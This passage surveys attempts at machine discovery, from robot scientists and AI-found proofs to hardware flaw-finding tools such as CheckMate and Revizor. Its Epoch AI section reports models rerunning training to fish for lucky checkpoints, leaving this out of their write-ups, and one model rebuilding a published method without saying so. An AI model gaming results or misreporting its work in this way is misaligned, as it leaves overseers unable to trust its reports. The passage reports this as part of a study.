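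The 2026 yeast system went further, using data from a failed prediction to find something else that appears to be true. It had predicted that extra glutamine would help yeast withstand acetic acid, but the yeast grew worse. Measurements from that experiment led the system to a new hypothesis, that aminoadipate would protect yeast from formic acid. Aminoadipate did protect the yeast, at least partly, although its level inside the cells fell when the system had predicted a rise. But the new hypothesis had the same form as the old one, with a different nutrient and a different poison.

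No robot appears to have turned an anomaly into a new concept. *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, an OECD essay that King co-wrote, says that automated systems should ideally be able to treat accidents as a source of ideas, as people do, but that the best AI at the time could not define its own hypothesis space. The physicist Mario Krenn and his co-authors want to turn surprise and curiosity into goals that a computer can calculate. This might help a robot pick out an odd result. Doing so is also a problem in web security research, where most odd responses from a server mean nothing.

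Even after noticing the oddity, Adam could have got BCY1 right only by doubting an explanation that fitted its growth curves very well, thinking of a regulator, and testing that idea with a different kind of experiment. A language model could now suggest the regulator. Testing it is harder, because every robot scientist that Kramer and colleagues know of can run only a small set of standard experiments. They add that creating a whole new theory, with its own terms and measuring devices, "has not been addressed yet at all".

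## Language models in mathematics and research tasks

A robot scientist can test only what its equipment can measure. In mathematics, a computer can check an idea without lab equipment, and a language model can state the idea without its builders supplying a special vocabulary. If a narrow vocabulary held back programs such as AM and Bacon, language models should get past that limit in mathematics first.

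### Program search with an automatic score

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, searches for short programs that build mathematical objects. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) tried it on the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest cap set, which is a collection of points in a grid with no three in a line, where a line may leave one side of the grid and come back in on the other. Each point in the grid has eight coordinates, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3^8, or 6,561, points.

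1. People write the evaluator, a program that checks that a collection really is a cap set and counts its points.
2. They also write most of the solving program. It goes through the grid in some order and adds every point that doesn't put three in a line. The order comes from a function that gives each point a priority, and this function is the only part that the search changes.
3. The system shows a language model a couple of the better priority functions found so far, and the model writes a new one.
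4. The system runs the new function, scores the result and adds it to a pool. From time to time it clears out the weaker part of the pool.

After something like a million proposals, FunSearch had a cap set of 512 points. The largest that mathematicians had known of had 496.

Python can express any ordering of the points that a computer can calculate, so the answer was in the hypothesis space from the start. The language model made the search practical. Lenat had to cut Eurisko's heuristics into pieces of about three lines so that changes to them would stop breaking everything. A model trained on a lot of code can rewrite a longer function, and the new version will often still run and do something sensible.

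People also supplied a concept partway through work on a related problem. The researchers read one of the winning programs and noticed that the object it built had a symmetry they hadn't known about. They then restricted the search to symmetric objects and got better results. FunSearch's score only counted points, so nothing in it marked the symmetry as a finding.

AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, can rewrite whole files. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs (Novikov et al., 2025). It did this by rewriting a program that searches for such methods, an example of Wiggins's search one level up. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Its new answers were to problems for which people had already defined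 a numerical score, and neither system can start until someone has done that.

### Navier–Stokes and where the idea came from

The proofs of 2026 are a better test because their evaluator, Lean, hardly restricts the ideas a proof can use. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It accepts any valid argument, including one that uses new concepts.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The official statement lets a solver settle the question by finding a blowup in a fluid stirred by a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), OpenAI published a proof of such a blowup that month, which about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours. Quanta Magazine reported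 that the proof had passed a check in Lean.

The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years building blowups with an outside force, but their forces were rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, set out to remove the roughness in a private collaboration, with a lot of help from language models. In August they had smooth forces for several related equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made this possible, and says that no language model proposed the programme. The idea for these results therefore came from people, and a mathematician working with a language model carried it out in about a month.

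It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's model found the approach in its own proof independently. Buckmaster says that hardly anyone else was working on the forced version, and that a model would not arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. He also says OpenAI acknowledged that it first prompted its model after hearing about his work. He had been putting his drafts into OpenAI's coding tool throughout the project. OpenAI denies having seen the work and told Live Science that his prompts could not have influenced its model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Buckmaster had not seen the proof when he published his account, and said he was not accusing anyone.

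A hint could have helped a great deal even if nobody at OpenAI saw any of the drafts. Suppose there are 100 equally plausible ways to attack a problem, and each takes a day of computing to explore. Trying them in random order takes about 50 days on average. A rumour that a particular one is working reduces that to a day. Lenat had made the same point about his program Beings. The prompts and logs might show whether OpenAI's agents chose the forced route unaided, but outsiders can't read them. If they did, they picked a direction that a few experts had also picked, which is impressive but isn't a new concept.

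Buckmaster and Alpöge went on to prove blowup with no outside force at all, and announced it on 20 November.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

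The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes up to a number *x*. If the real part of the zero is β, the wave grows like *x*^β. The hypothesis is that β is ½ for every nontrivial zero, which would keep the total error in estimates of the count close to √*x* in size.

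*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three stages.

1. The hard part is an estimate. It establishes that, on certain stretches of the number line, a weighted sum over the primes never rises much above √*x*. There are such stretches arbitrarily far out.
2. This rules out any β greater than ½. If β were 0.6, for instance, the wave would grow tenfold relative to √*x* each time *x* grew by a factor of 10^10. However faint it was at first, it would eventually break through the ceiling.
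3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, β and 1 − β, so there can't be any below ½ either.

Mathematicians understood the second and third stages well before 2026. The estimate uses established tools from other parts of number theory, including theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory. The proof seems to be new in how it combines these tools to control a sum over primes.

In March 2026, Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. Zador, who notes that he isn't a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to the way the chess computer Deep Blue searched through moves. The proof's ingredients fit Tao's second possibility better than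 the first, which would make it a combination in Boden's terms. The 1998 article on SQL injection was arguably a combination too, so the absence of a new theory doesn't settle whether the proof contains a new idea.

The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is certainly correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files and running a second, independently written checker without errors. But Williams thinks the proof is too long and too rough to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

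We also don't know how much of the plan was Alpöge's. He has written that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he was keeping up earlier but doesn't show who first thought of approaching the primes this way. Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have reached the result, working without AI. He had shown colleagues a 900-page draft months before, and mathematicians are still checking it.

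A smaller result from August is better evidence that a model can produce a new idea. An unreleased version of Claude made progress on an open question about the zeta function. Scientific American quotes James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, as saying that the problem needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". A person posed the problem and guided the investigation, but Anthropic credits the argument to Claude.

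Claude also helped recognise what it had found. According to Anthropic, it had subagents look for mistakes and counterexamples and search 54 papers to check whether the result was already known, then offered to write it up. Adam did nothing like this when its yeast strains grew faster than expected. An expert's "seems" isn't a final verdict, and the announcement comes from the company that built the model. Still, none of the older programs both produced a new idea and flagged the result as worth publishing without people's help.

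### Solving problems and understanding them

In September 2026, before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that the real goal is understanding, and that solving these problems had only ever been a proxy for it. When people solved the problems, they usually gained understanding too, because it was hard to solve one without learning why the answer was true.

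In Fortune (2026), Buzzard explained understanding as making something "fit in your brain" well enough that you could reproduce the result from the idea. By that standard, mathematicians learn very little from a proof that no human has read through, beyond the fact that the theorem is true. Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for finding what he calls a result's "right proof".

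Several 2026 results needed people to interpret or shorten the AI's proof afterwards. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved a 60-year-old problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, the raw output was poor, and an expert had to work out what it meant. According to heise online's *Creative solution*, Tao and a colleague, Lichtman, then shortened the proof to bring out the key insight. The problem may have been easier than everyone assumed, and people may have had a mental block about it. That is encouraging for machine discovery, because a field's shared assumptions often keep people from seeing a new framing. A month or two later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians checked, shortened and commented on that proof.

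The medallists' argument has weaknesses. Knowing that a theorem is true is valuable by itself. Hundreds of papers prove results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on those results without understanding the proof. Understanding may also come sooner than the medallists feared, and AI can help. Rubinstein had a 164-page draft guide to the proof a day after the announcement and a 265-page version the next day, both written with the help of models from three companies. A shortened version of the proof followed on 25 November. But the guide doesn't yet explain the main difficulty. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

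In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. That judgement is fair if finding proofs is the hardest part of mathematics, which the medallists would presumably deny.

Their distinction matters differently in computer security, because an attack does damage whether or not anyone understands it. A machine that only solves problems can therefore still be dangerous. But, as with SQL injection, a single success leads to a class of attacks only if a person or system works out the general idea behind it.

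### Telling discovery from recall

A language model that seems to discover something, such as Kepler's law, may be repeating what it read in training, a problem known as contamination. Contamination is unlikely to explain a proof of an open problem, because nobody had published the answer. Even then, the model may have read the decisive hint in a paper or forum post that specialists had overlooked.

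When testers use research that people have already done, they have to hide the answer from the model. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) turns 100 research questions into tasks by describing what scientists knew and what puzzled them, while withholding the published outcome. That works only if the model didn't learn the outcome in training. Unpublished work is safer, and the web security researcher James Kettle has used an unpublished technique as a test of this kind. Testers can also choose a discovery that people made after the model's training data ends.

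Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested an extreme version of the third method, which is to train a model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence that a model can make new discoveries. Failure would be weaker evidence that it can't, because there is so little text from before 1911 that the model would be much weaker than current ones in every respect.

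*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a modern test of this kind, run by the research group Epoch AI. The human discovery was SDPO, a recently published method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, whose training data ended too early to include the SDPO paper. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, without internet access, and had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the models' gains with SDPO's.

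On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared the methods over equal time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs many times and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 noted that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Eurisko's heuristic H59 had likewise raised its own score without doing anything useful.

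Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and they had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Without the search log, a reader could have taken its solution for an independent discovery. Yet neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the original result, and Epoch reports that giving a model the paper wasn't enough either, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain the low scores.

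### Research without an automatic score

Unlike Epoch's agents, the agent in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had no number to improve. The researchers gave it the central questions of two papers that other teams had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. Members of those teams then reviewed what the agent wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

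Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credits for computing. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

| Criterion (out of 4) | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 2 |
| Significance | 2 | 2 |
| Originality | 3 | 2 |

The personas paper received its highest score for originality. The reviewers also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled those the reviewers had started with. The problems came later. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was disappointing. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Kirgis and colleagues report that both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

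A search that abandons a good idea after one weak test fails the same way as a fuzzer that detects only crashes. These agents needed a better way to tell a wrong idea from one they had tested badly, and more ideas would not have helped them much.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading and had their own preferred answers. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are now several months old, and a budget of $3,000 is tiny compared with 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, so the missing score doesn't entirely explain the gap between these results and the mathematical ones.

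The score probably explains much of this, however. Kirgis and colleagues point to several studies in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as making a small language model train faster. In mathematics, an agent can use Lean to check a proof for gaps as often as it needs to. The agents in this experiment had to rely on other AI systems to review their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the AI reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the reviews listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

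If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train models, which might then improve at open-ended research as quickly as they have at mathematics. The experiment can't show whether such a reviewer is close, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have judged them correctly.

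## Flaw-finding tools that search a space set by people

Security researchers have had an automatic score for decades, because program crashes are easy to notice. Tools built around that score have found many flaws, nearly all of kinds that people had already described. Attacks on processors and memory chips are a good case for studying why, because their history is well documented and researchers have since built several tools to search for the same flaws.

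### What fuzzers and solvers can register

Most modern fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new parts, and modify those to make more inputs. This feedback can let a fuzzer find a required sequence of bytes one byte at a time instead of guessing the whole sequence at once.

The fuzzer reports inputs that trigger a separate check, usually for a crash. Many memory errors don't cause a crash, so testers often add a sanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. Programmers can also write assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a certain point in the program, for example that no account balance is negative. Assertions can catch almost any kind of mistake, but only if somebody thought of the rule that the mistake breaks.

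Symbolic execution uses algebra instead of guessing. The tool treats the input as an unknown, x, and follows the program while collecting the conditions that x must meet to reach each point. If a program fails only when 3x + 7 = 3,000,007, a solver finds x = 1,000,000 at once. A fuzzer guessing random 32-bit numbers 10,000 times a second would take about five days on average. The drawback is that the number of routes through a program grows very fast. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no choices has about a trillion routes.

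People also have to tell a solver what counts as a failure. *SMT solvers for software security* (Vanegue, Heelan and Rolles, 2012) reported that solvers do very well once people have defined the problem, but "do not define the problem automatically". The same is true of programs that write exploits. Heelan's *PhD Thesis* describes an early approach in which people specify what a successful exploit would look like and ask a solver for an input that produces it. He says this works against targets with few protections, but scaling it to something like a web browser is still an open problem.

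DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, combined these methods in its Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final, in August 2016, seven machines attacked and defended programs for hours without human help. Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. The organisers had written the programs for the contest and planted flaws in them, some modelled on famous historical ones. A machine could prove that it had found a flaw by taking control of what the program did next or by reading bytes from a secret area of memory. The machines found and exploited memory errors in a number of the programs, all new instances of old classes of flaw, and they also wrote repairs. A machine could reach the secret bytes by any route, but the programs ran on a stripped-down system that offered few unusual ones.

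### Rowhammer

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip rewrites every row of bits many times a second. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel reported that rapidly and repeatedly reading one row could drain charge from the rows beside it and change their contents before the next rewrite. They found the effect in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. They presented it as a way for a program to alter memory it has no permission to write to by using its own memory heavily.

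Engineers had worried about interference between neighbouring cells since the early days of memory chips, and Intel had applied for patents on countermeasures to "row hammer" before the 2014 report. Chip makers saw it as a reliability problem. In 2015, researchers at Google used it to take over a computer, confirming that it was also a security problem.

### Spectre and Meltdown

A processor can get data from its nearest cache, a small store of recently used data, in about five clock cycles, but fetching it from main memory takes around 200. To avoid waiting, the processor predicts what the program will do next and starts on it, which engineers call speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. But anything it fetched in the meantime may still be in the cache, and a program can detect this by timing how long the data takes to load.

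Until 2018, as Trippel, Lustig and Martonosi (2018) explain in *CheckMate*, designers assumed that erasing the official results of a wrong guess was enough. Two framings showed that it wasn't:

- Meltdown: a processor may briefly work with data that a program has no right to read, before the failed permission check takes effect, and this work leaves traces in the cache.
- Spectre: an attacker can influence a processor's guesses so that another program briefly runs steps it would never properly run, and those steps leave traces of its data.

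Even the count of two depends partly on how researchers chose to classify the variants. According to Communications of the ACM, one discoverer, Jann Horn, described three variants, which other researchers then grouped into two types.

Hints of Meltdown had been accumulating for a long time. Hackaday (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s that warned about fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, the security researcher Anders Fogh (2018) traces the later steps, starting with work from around 2005 on spying through the cache. In 2013, another group noticed that when an ordinary program tries to read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, the processor does much of the work before it refuses. This revealed how the kernel had laid out its memory, though not what was in it. By the end of 2016, researchers had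 also found leaks from the part of the processor that guesses which way a program will branch. Fogh compares the field to a map on which Meltdown was by then "a single blind spot".

Fogh drew that map after the discovery, when the gap was easy to see. He adds that most people probably didn't believe there was a bug there. He made the connection to speculative execution around the turn of 2017, while preparing a talk. In March he took the idea to colleagues at Graz University of Technology in Austria. All of them, Fogh included, were very sceptical and had other work to finish, so they put the idea aside.

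Fogh returned to it that summer in his spare time. The experiment, which he published as *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017), had two parts, both run on an ordinary Intel processor. The first tested whether a processor keeps working after a forbidden read and whether this leaves a trace. Fogh found that both were true, since the test data loaded in about 71 cycles when the processor had run ahead and fetched it, and about 286 when it hadn't. The second tested whether the trace depended on the forbidden data. Fogh saw no sign that it did, and concluded that the processor probably replaced the data with zero.

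That was the wrong conclusion about Intel's processors in general, as Meltdown soon proved. Fogh had the right idea, but his test gave a negative result. He still recognised that the first result was bad news in itself, and wrote that he felt he had opened a "Pandora's box". A program that only recorded whether the attack worked would have counted the whole experiment as a failure.

The Taipei Times (2018) reports that Horn, a 22-year-old at Google's Project Zero, found both flaws first, in April 2017, and told Intel, AMD and ARM about them on 1 June. The Graz group had built a defence against Meltdown without knowing about the attack. In May 2017, Gruss (2017) offered Linux developers a patch that hid the kernel's memory from ordinary programs, to stop them working out its layout. The group later wondered why large companies were so eager to get the patch into Linux, and guessed that the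 companies must be hiding a much worse problem. Three teams shared the credit for discovering Meltdown independently, and two for Spectre.

Independent discoveries within months of each other suggest that the idea was by then fairly easy to reach, at least for a specialist who had read the recent papers. The same people also kept reaching the same smaller results at about the same time. In 2015, Daniel Gruss of the Graz group announced that he could cause Rowhammer errors from a web page's code, and Fogh worked out how the night before Gruss published the method. The framing was still not trivial, since chips had been vulnerable for about two decades and the last steps became short only because many people had taken the earlier ones.

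Fogh had also automated part of his own search. *Covert Shotgun* (Fogh, 2016) describes a tool that looked for ways two programs sharing a processor core could pass messages that the system was supposed to prevent. The tool timed an instruction in one program while the other program ran each of two instructions in turn. If the times clearly differed, the pair could serve as a signal. With a list of just 12 instructions, the tool ran 936 tests and found 521 usable signals.

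Covert Shotgun automatically found leaks on a vulnerable processor more than a year before Spectre became public, but it could not have found Spectre. As Fogh pointed out, it registered only differences in how long instructions took, so it missed even the cache leaks that people already knew about. More instructions or more computing time would have produced more signals of the same kind. The tool did contribute in another way, because Fogh thought of speculative execution while preparing a talk about it.

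### Searches built on known attacks

Caroline Trippel and colleagues started work on their tool, CheckMate, before the January 2018 announcement. CheckMate takes a model of a processor and an attack pattern, both written in formal logic. The model lists the stages an instruction passes through and the order in which events can happen. The attack pattern is a short sequence of events that would reveal a secret.

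CheckMate then looks for small programs that could produce the pattern. It draws each candidate run as a graph, with an arrow from each event to the events that must come after it. If the arrows form a loop, some event would have to happen before itself, so the run is impossible. A graph with the attack pattern and no loops represents a possible attack.

The first pattern was Flush+Reload, a cache attack known for several years. The attacker removes an item from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to load again. A fast load means something else has fetched it in the meantime. *CPU and DRAM Bugs Attacks and Defenses* (Martonosi and Saroiu, 2018) reports that CheckMate produced the ordinary Flush+Reload attack with programs of four instructions, Meltdown with five instructions in 28 minutes, and Spectre with six in 101 minutes. The six-instruction search went on to list 1,144 programs.

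CheckMate derived both attacks from a pattern that was older than either of them. A later paper from the same team, *Security Verification via Automatic Hardware-Aware Exploit Synthesis* (Trippel, Lustig and Martonosi, 2019), contrasts this with the decades in which people had missed them. The comparison overstates what the tool did, because its model of the processor already included the facts whose importance people had missed: speculation, a permission check that could come after the data had arrived, and a cache that kept what a wrong guess had fetched. Once those facts were in the model, the answer left to find was five or six instructions long. The case study was also published after the attacks had been disclosed. As in Bacon's success with Kepler's law, the tool did the last step correctly after people had picked out the relevant facts.

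CheckMate did find two new attacks when the team swapped in another old pattern, Prime+Probe, in which the attacker fills part of the cache and later checks what has been removed. The team named the attacks MeltdownPrime and SpectrePrime. Both use two processor cores and exploit the fact that when one core prepares to write data that it may never write, it can remove the other core's copy. Trippel and colleagues tried SpectrePrime on a real Intel processor and read secrets with 99.95% accuracy. The existing software defences against Meltdown and Spectre also stop these versions. The attacks still count as new techniques because they use a different route and any processor that behaves the same way is vulnerable to them.

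Transynther, from 2020, started even closer to known attacks. It made random changes to Meltdown-type programs and tested whether the results leaked data (Tol, Derya and Sunar, 2025, *μRL*). It found Medusa, which takes data from a buffer that Intel processors use to combine writes. *μRL* adds that Transynther could find Medusa because the attack needs only mild changes to existing variants. Medusa is new because it draws on a source of data that nobody had used, but the advance is modest because the idea of taking data from a processor's internal buffers was already public.

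*Osiris* (2021) again used sequences of three instructions, much as Fogh had. The first resets some hidden part of the processor, the second may disturb it, and the third measures any change by how long it takes to run. People chose this structure, and the tool filled the three slots from the processor's instruction set. It found known side channels (unintended signals that give away information) and four new ones. One of them led to a way to locate the kernel in memory despite the latest hardware fixes. These too are new techniques at most, because timing was already the standard way to look for a side channel.

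### Searches with broader tests

The three tools above had some form of known attack built in. Revizor, developed by a group at Microsoft and several universities, instead starts from a contract, which is a statement of what a processor is allowed to reveal. For example, a contract may let an observer learn only which addresses a program uses in its ordinary step-by-step execution. Revizor writes random programs and runs each on pairs of inputs that should look identical under the contract. If the processor's cache shows a difference, the processor has leaked information that the contract doesn't allow it to reveal.

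*Revizor* (2021) reports that the tool detected Spectre, two later families of attack and some new variants on real Intel processors, with no false alarms. But the search was slow, which Microsoft's *Hunting speculative information leaks with Revizor* says held back the discovery of entirely new classes of leak. The team made testing up to a hundred times faster and then found two unknown kinds of leak, one in instructions that compare strings and one in division, that earlier manual and automatic searches had missed. Both are again new techniques within the class that Spectre and Meltdown opened, but they are stronger evidence than Medusa's findings because nobody had given Revizor an attack to vary.

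In 2025, Tol and colleagues set out to build an AI agent that could find new processor flaws like Meltdown and Spectre. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. Their agent built sequences of up to ten instructions, chosen from 12,598 on one Intel processor and 3,996 on another. Ignoring the data each instruction works on, the first list allows about 10^41 sequences of ten, far too many to search blindly. After several weeks of runs, the team identified eight mechanisms that it had not seen documented. In one, the processor runs ahead after a floating-point error that it is set to ignore.

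They call these new classes, but the evaluator already contained the idea that wrong guesses can leak secrets. The reward was the amount of work the processor wasted on wrong guesses plus the number of test bytes that leaked, divided by the length of the sequence. The system's best results are new techniques because they trigger speculation in new ways. A few appeared on only one of the two processors, so they may just be new instances. People also had to analyse the sequences to work out the mechanisms.

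*TREVEX* (2026) is the most recent of these tools and among the broadest. According to the paper, earlier automatic methods only varied known attacks or needed things an outsider rarely has, such as the processor's design files. TREVEX runs an attacker and a victim side by side on one core, using the same or similar instructions. This fills the core's hidden buffers with the victim's data, even if nobody knows which buffers matter. TREVEX then checks operations that have only one correct result and flags any that leave traces of more than one in the cache.

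According to SecWest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026), the team tested each processor for 25 hours, with 140 million runs. Across 20 designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese firm Zhaoxin, TREVEX produced four findings, which differ in how new they are. One is a new instance, on Zhaoxin's processors, of a flaw known on others since 2021. Another, FP-DSS, is a new technique that lets an attacker pick up data left behind in the unit that divides numbers on older AMD processors. It can work from a malicious website and reach the operating system's data, though AMD thinks the practical risk is limited.

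TREVEX also found a new trigger for the 2021 flaw. The known trigger was an input so close to zero that the processor needs a slow special procedure to handle it. The new one is a pair of normal inputs whose product is that small. The researchers first reported this as a new issue, while AMD holds that the 2021 description already covers it. SecWest finds AMD's position defensible but points out that some software may check only for unusual inputs and would miss the new trigger.

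### Whether a general test would have found Spectre

None of these tools has produced a new framing, but that is weak evidence that machines can only fill in variants of what people have thought of. Almost all the tools date from after January 2018, too late to find Spectre first, and their builders wanted to find more flaws like it. A better question is whether a tool with a general test can find Spectre without being given information about it (one proposal would ask a similar question of AI).

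A contract like Revizor's depends on the idea that a processor can give correct answers and still leak secrets through timing, which was well established by 2005. The contract includes nothing about guesses, permission checks or any particular attack, so in principle somebody could have written it then and used a search to find out how processors broke it.

The closest thing to a direct experiment is Phantom Trails. De Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues, in *Phantom Trails*, searched BOOM, a processor whose design is public. For each random program, the tool works as follows:

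1. It runs the program on a simple simulator that follows the official instructions and never guesses, and lists every memory location the program uses.
2. It marks everything else in memory as secret.
3. It runs the program again on a detailed simulation of the processor and tracks the marked data.
4. If any marked data reaches the processor's registers, where it works on data, the tool reports a leak.

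The search began with a program containing a single instruction that did nothing. The team ran the search ten times, and every run found all five known types of flaw on BOOM.

| Flaw | Programs tried, on average | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | 410 | 12 seconds |
| Spectre, wrong guess at a branch | 15,000 | 10 minutes |
| Spectre, wrong guess at a return from a function | 56,000 | 51 minutes |
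| Spectre, wrong guess at the target of a jump | 528,000 | 7 hours |
| Spectre, wrong guess about an earlier write | 853,000 | 11 hours |

It also found a new variant, in which repeated wrong guesses at one instruction spoil the guesses at a nearby one that the attacker doesn't control.

Much of the difference between the tools came from the test each used to detect a flaw. An earlier tool, SpecDoctor, reported a flaw only after a test program had obtained a secret and leaked it through a side channel. A random program is unlikely to do both, so SpecDoctor's builders supplied fragments modelled on known attacks. When de Faveri Tron and colleagues removed two of these fragments, SpecDoctor failed to find Meltdown in ten eight-hour runs, even though they had also dropped the requirement to leak the secret. Phantom Trails found it in about nine seconds on the same version of BOOM. It needed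 no attack fragments because it treated any unused data as secret and reported a flaw at the first step of an attack.

But the builders knew what they were looking for. They gave the program generator general hints, such as to reuse registers and produce working function calls. Without the hints, a single seven-day run on a smaller machine found none of the five flaws. The hints aren't specific to Spectre, and someone testing processors in 2010 might well have used similar ones. Still, it is easier to choose good hints when you can check whether they lead to flaws you already know about.

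Phantom Trails also needs the processor's design files, which in the 2000s would have limited such a test mostly to the manufacturers, who already ran detailed simulations of their designs. Revizor needs only the finished chip, and it found Spectre too. So a general test would probably have found examples of Spectre years earlier if someone had built one and given it enough time.

It is less certain that anyone would have understood the examples. A processor that guesses inevitably fetches data that the program never officially uses, so before 2018 an engineer could have dismissed the alarms from Phantom Trails as normal behavior. Microsoft dismissed SQL injection in much the same way, and the warning from the early 1990s led to no known attack for more than twenty years. Revizor's alarms would have been harder to dismiss, because they report a difference that another program could observe.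 When Fogh got a similar result by hand in July 2017, he saw its importance immediately, but in 2005 the same output might have been listed as a minor oddity.

Phantom Trails would miss Rowhammer, because a simulation of a chip's logic leaves out the leaking charge. Memory testers that ran on real chips had a suitable evaluator long before 2014. They wrote a pattern into memory, read it back and reported any bit that had changed, which would have caught Rowhammer without any knowledge of the cause. But they didn't normally read the same row hundreds of thousands of times between one rewrite and the next, so the errors rarely appeared. Once people knew to do that, automatic search helped too. Tol and colleagues cite a fuzzer that found irregular read patterns that made the attack work on a large class of memory chips. MemTest86, a widely used memory tester, has since added a hammer test.

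## The record of flaws found by language models

Language models can read a program's source code, its documentation and its programmers' comments, so they can look for flaws that the processor tools had no way to describe. By late 2026 they had found thousands of flaws in software that people use every day. Apart from some weaknesses in ciphers and the web techniques that one autonomous system set out to invent, most of the publicly described discoveries are new instances, a few are arguably new techniques, and none is clearly a new framing. It is hard to tell how much this shows about the models, because people choose what the models look for and how to classify the results.

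### How an agent works through a codebase

People usually give an agent a copy of the program, a computer to run it on, and a goal, such as finding a memory error. The work then goes roughly like this:

1. The agent reads part of the code and forms a suspicion, for instance that a function trusts a length that a stranger supplied.
2. It traces the code to see whether a stranger's data can actually reach that function.
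3. It writes a test, runs it and looks at what happens. If nothing does, it changes the test or drops the idea.
4. Other agents, or ordinary software, remove duplicates and try to refute the remaining claims.
5. A person reviews what is left, usually with a working demonstration and sometimes with a proposed fix.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built a system of this kind on top of its fuzzing equipment and ran many agents in parallel. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla credited 271 bugs in one version of Firefox to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity.

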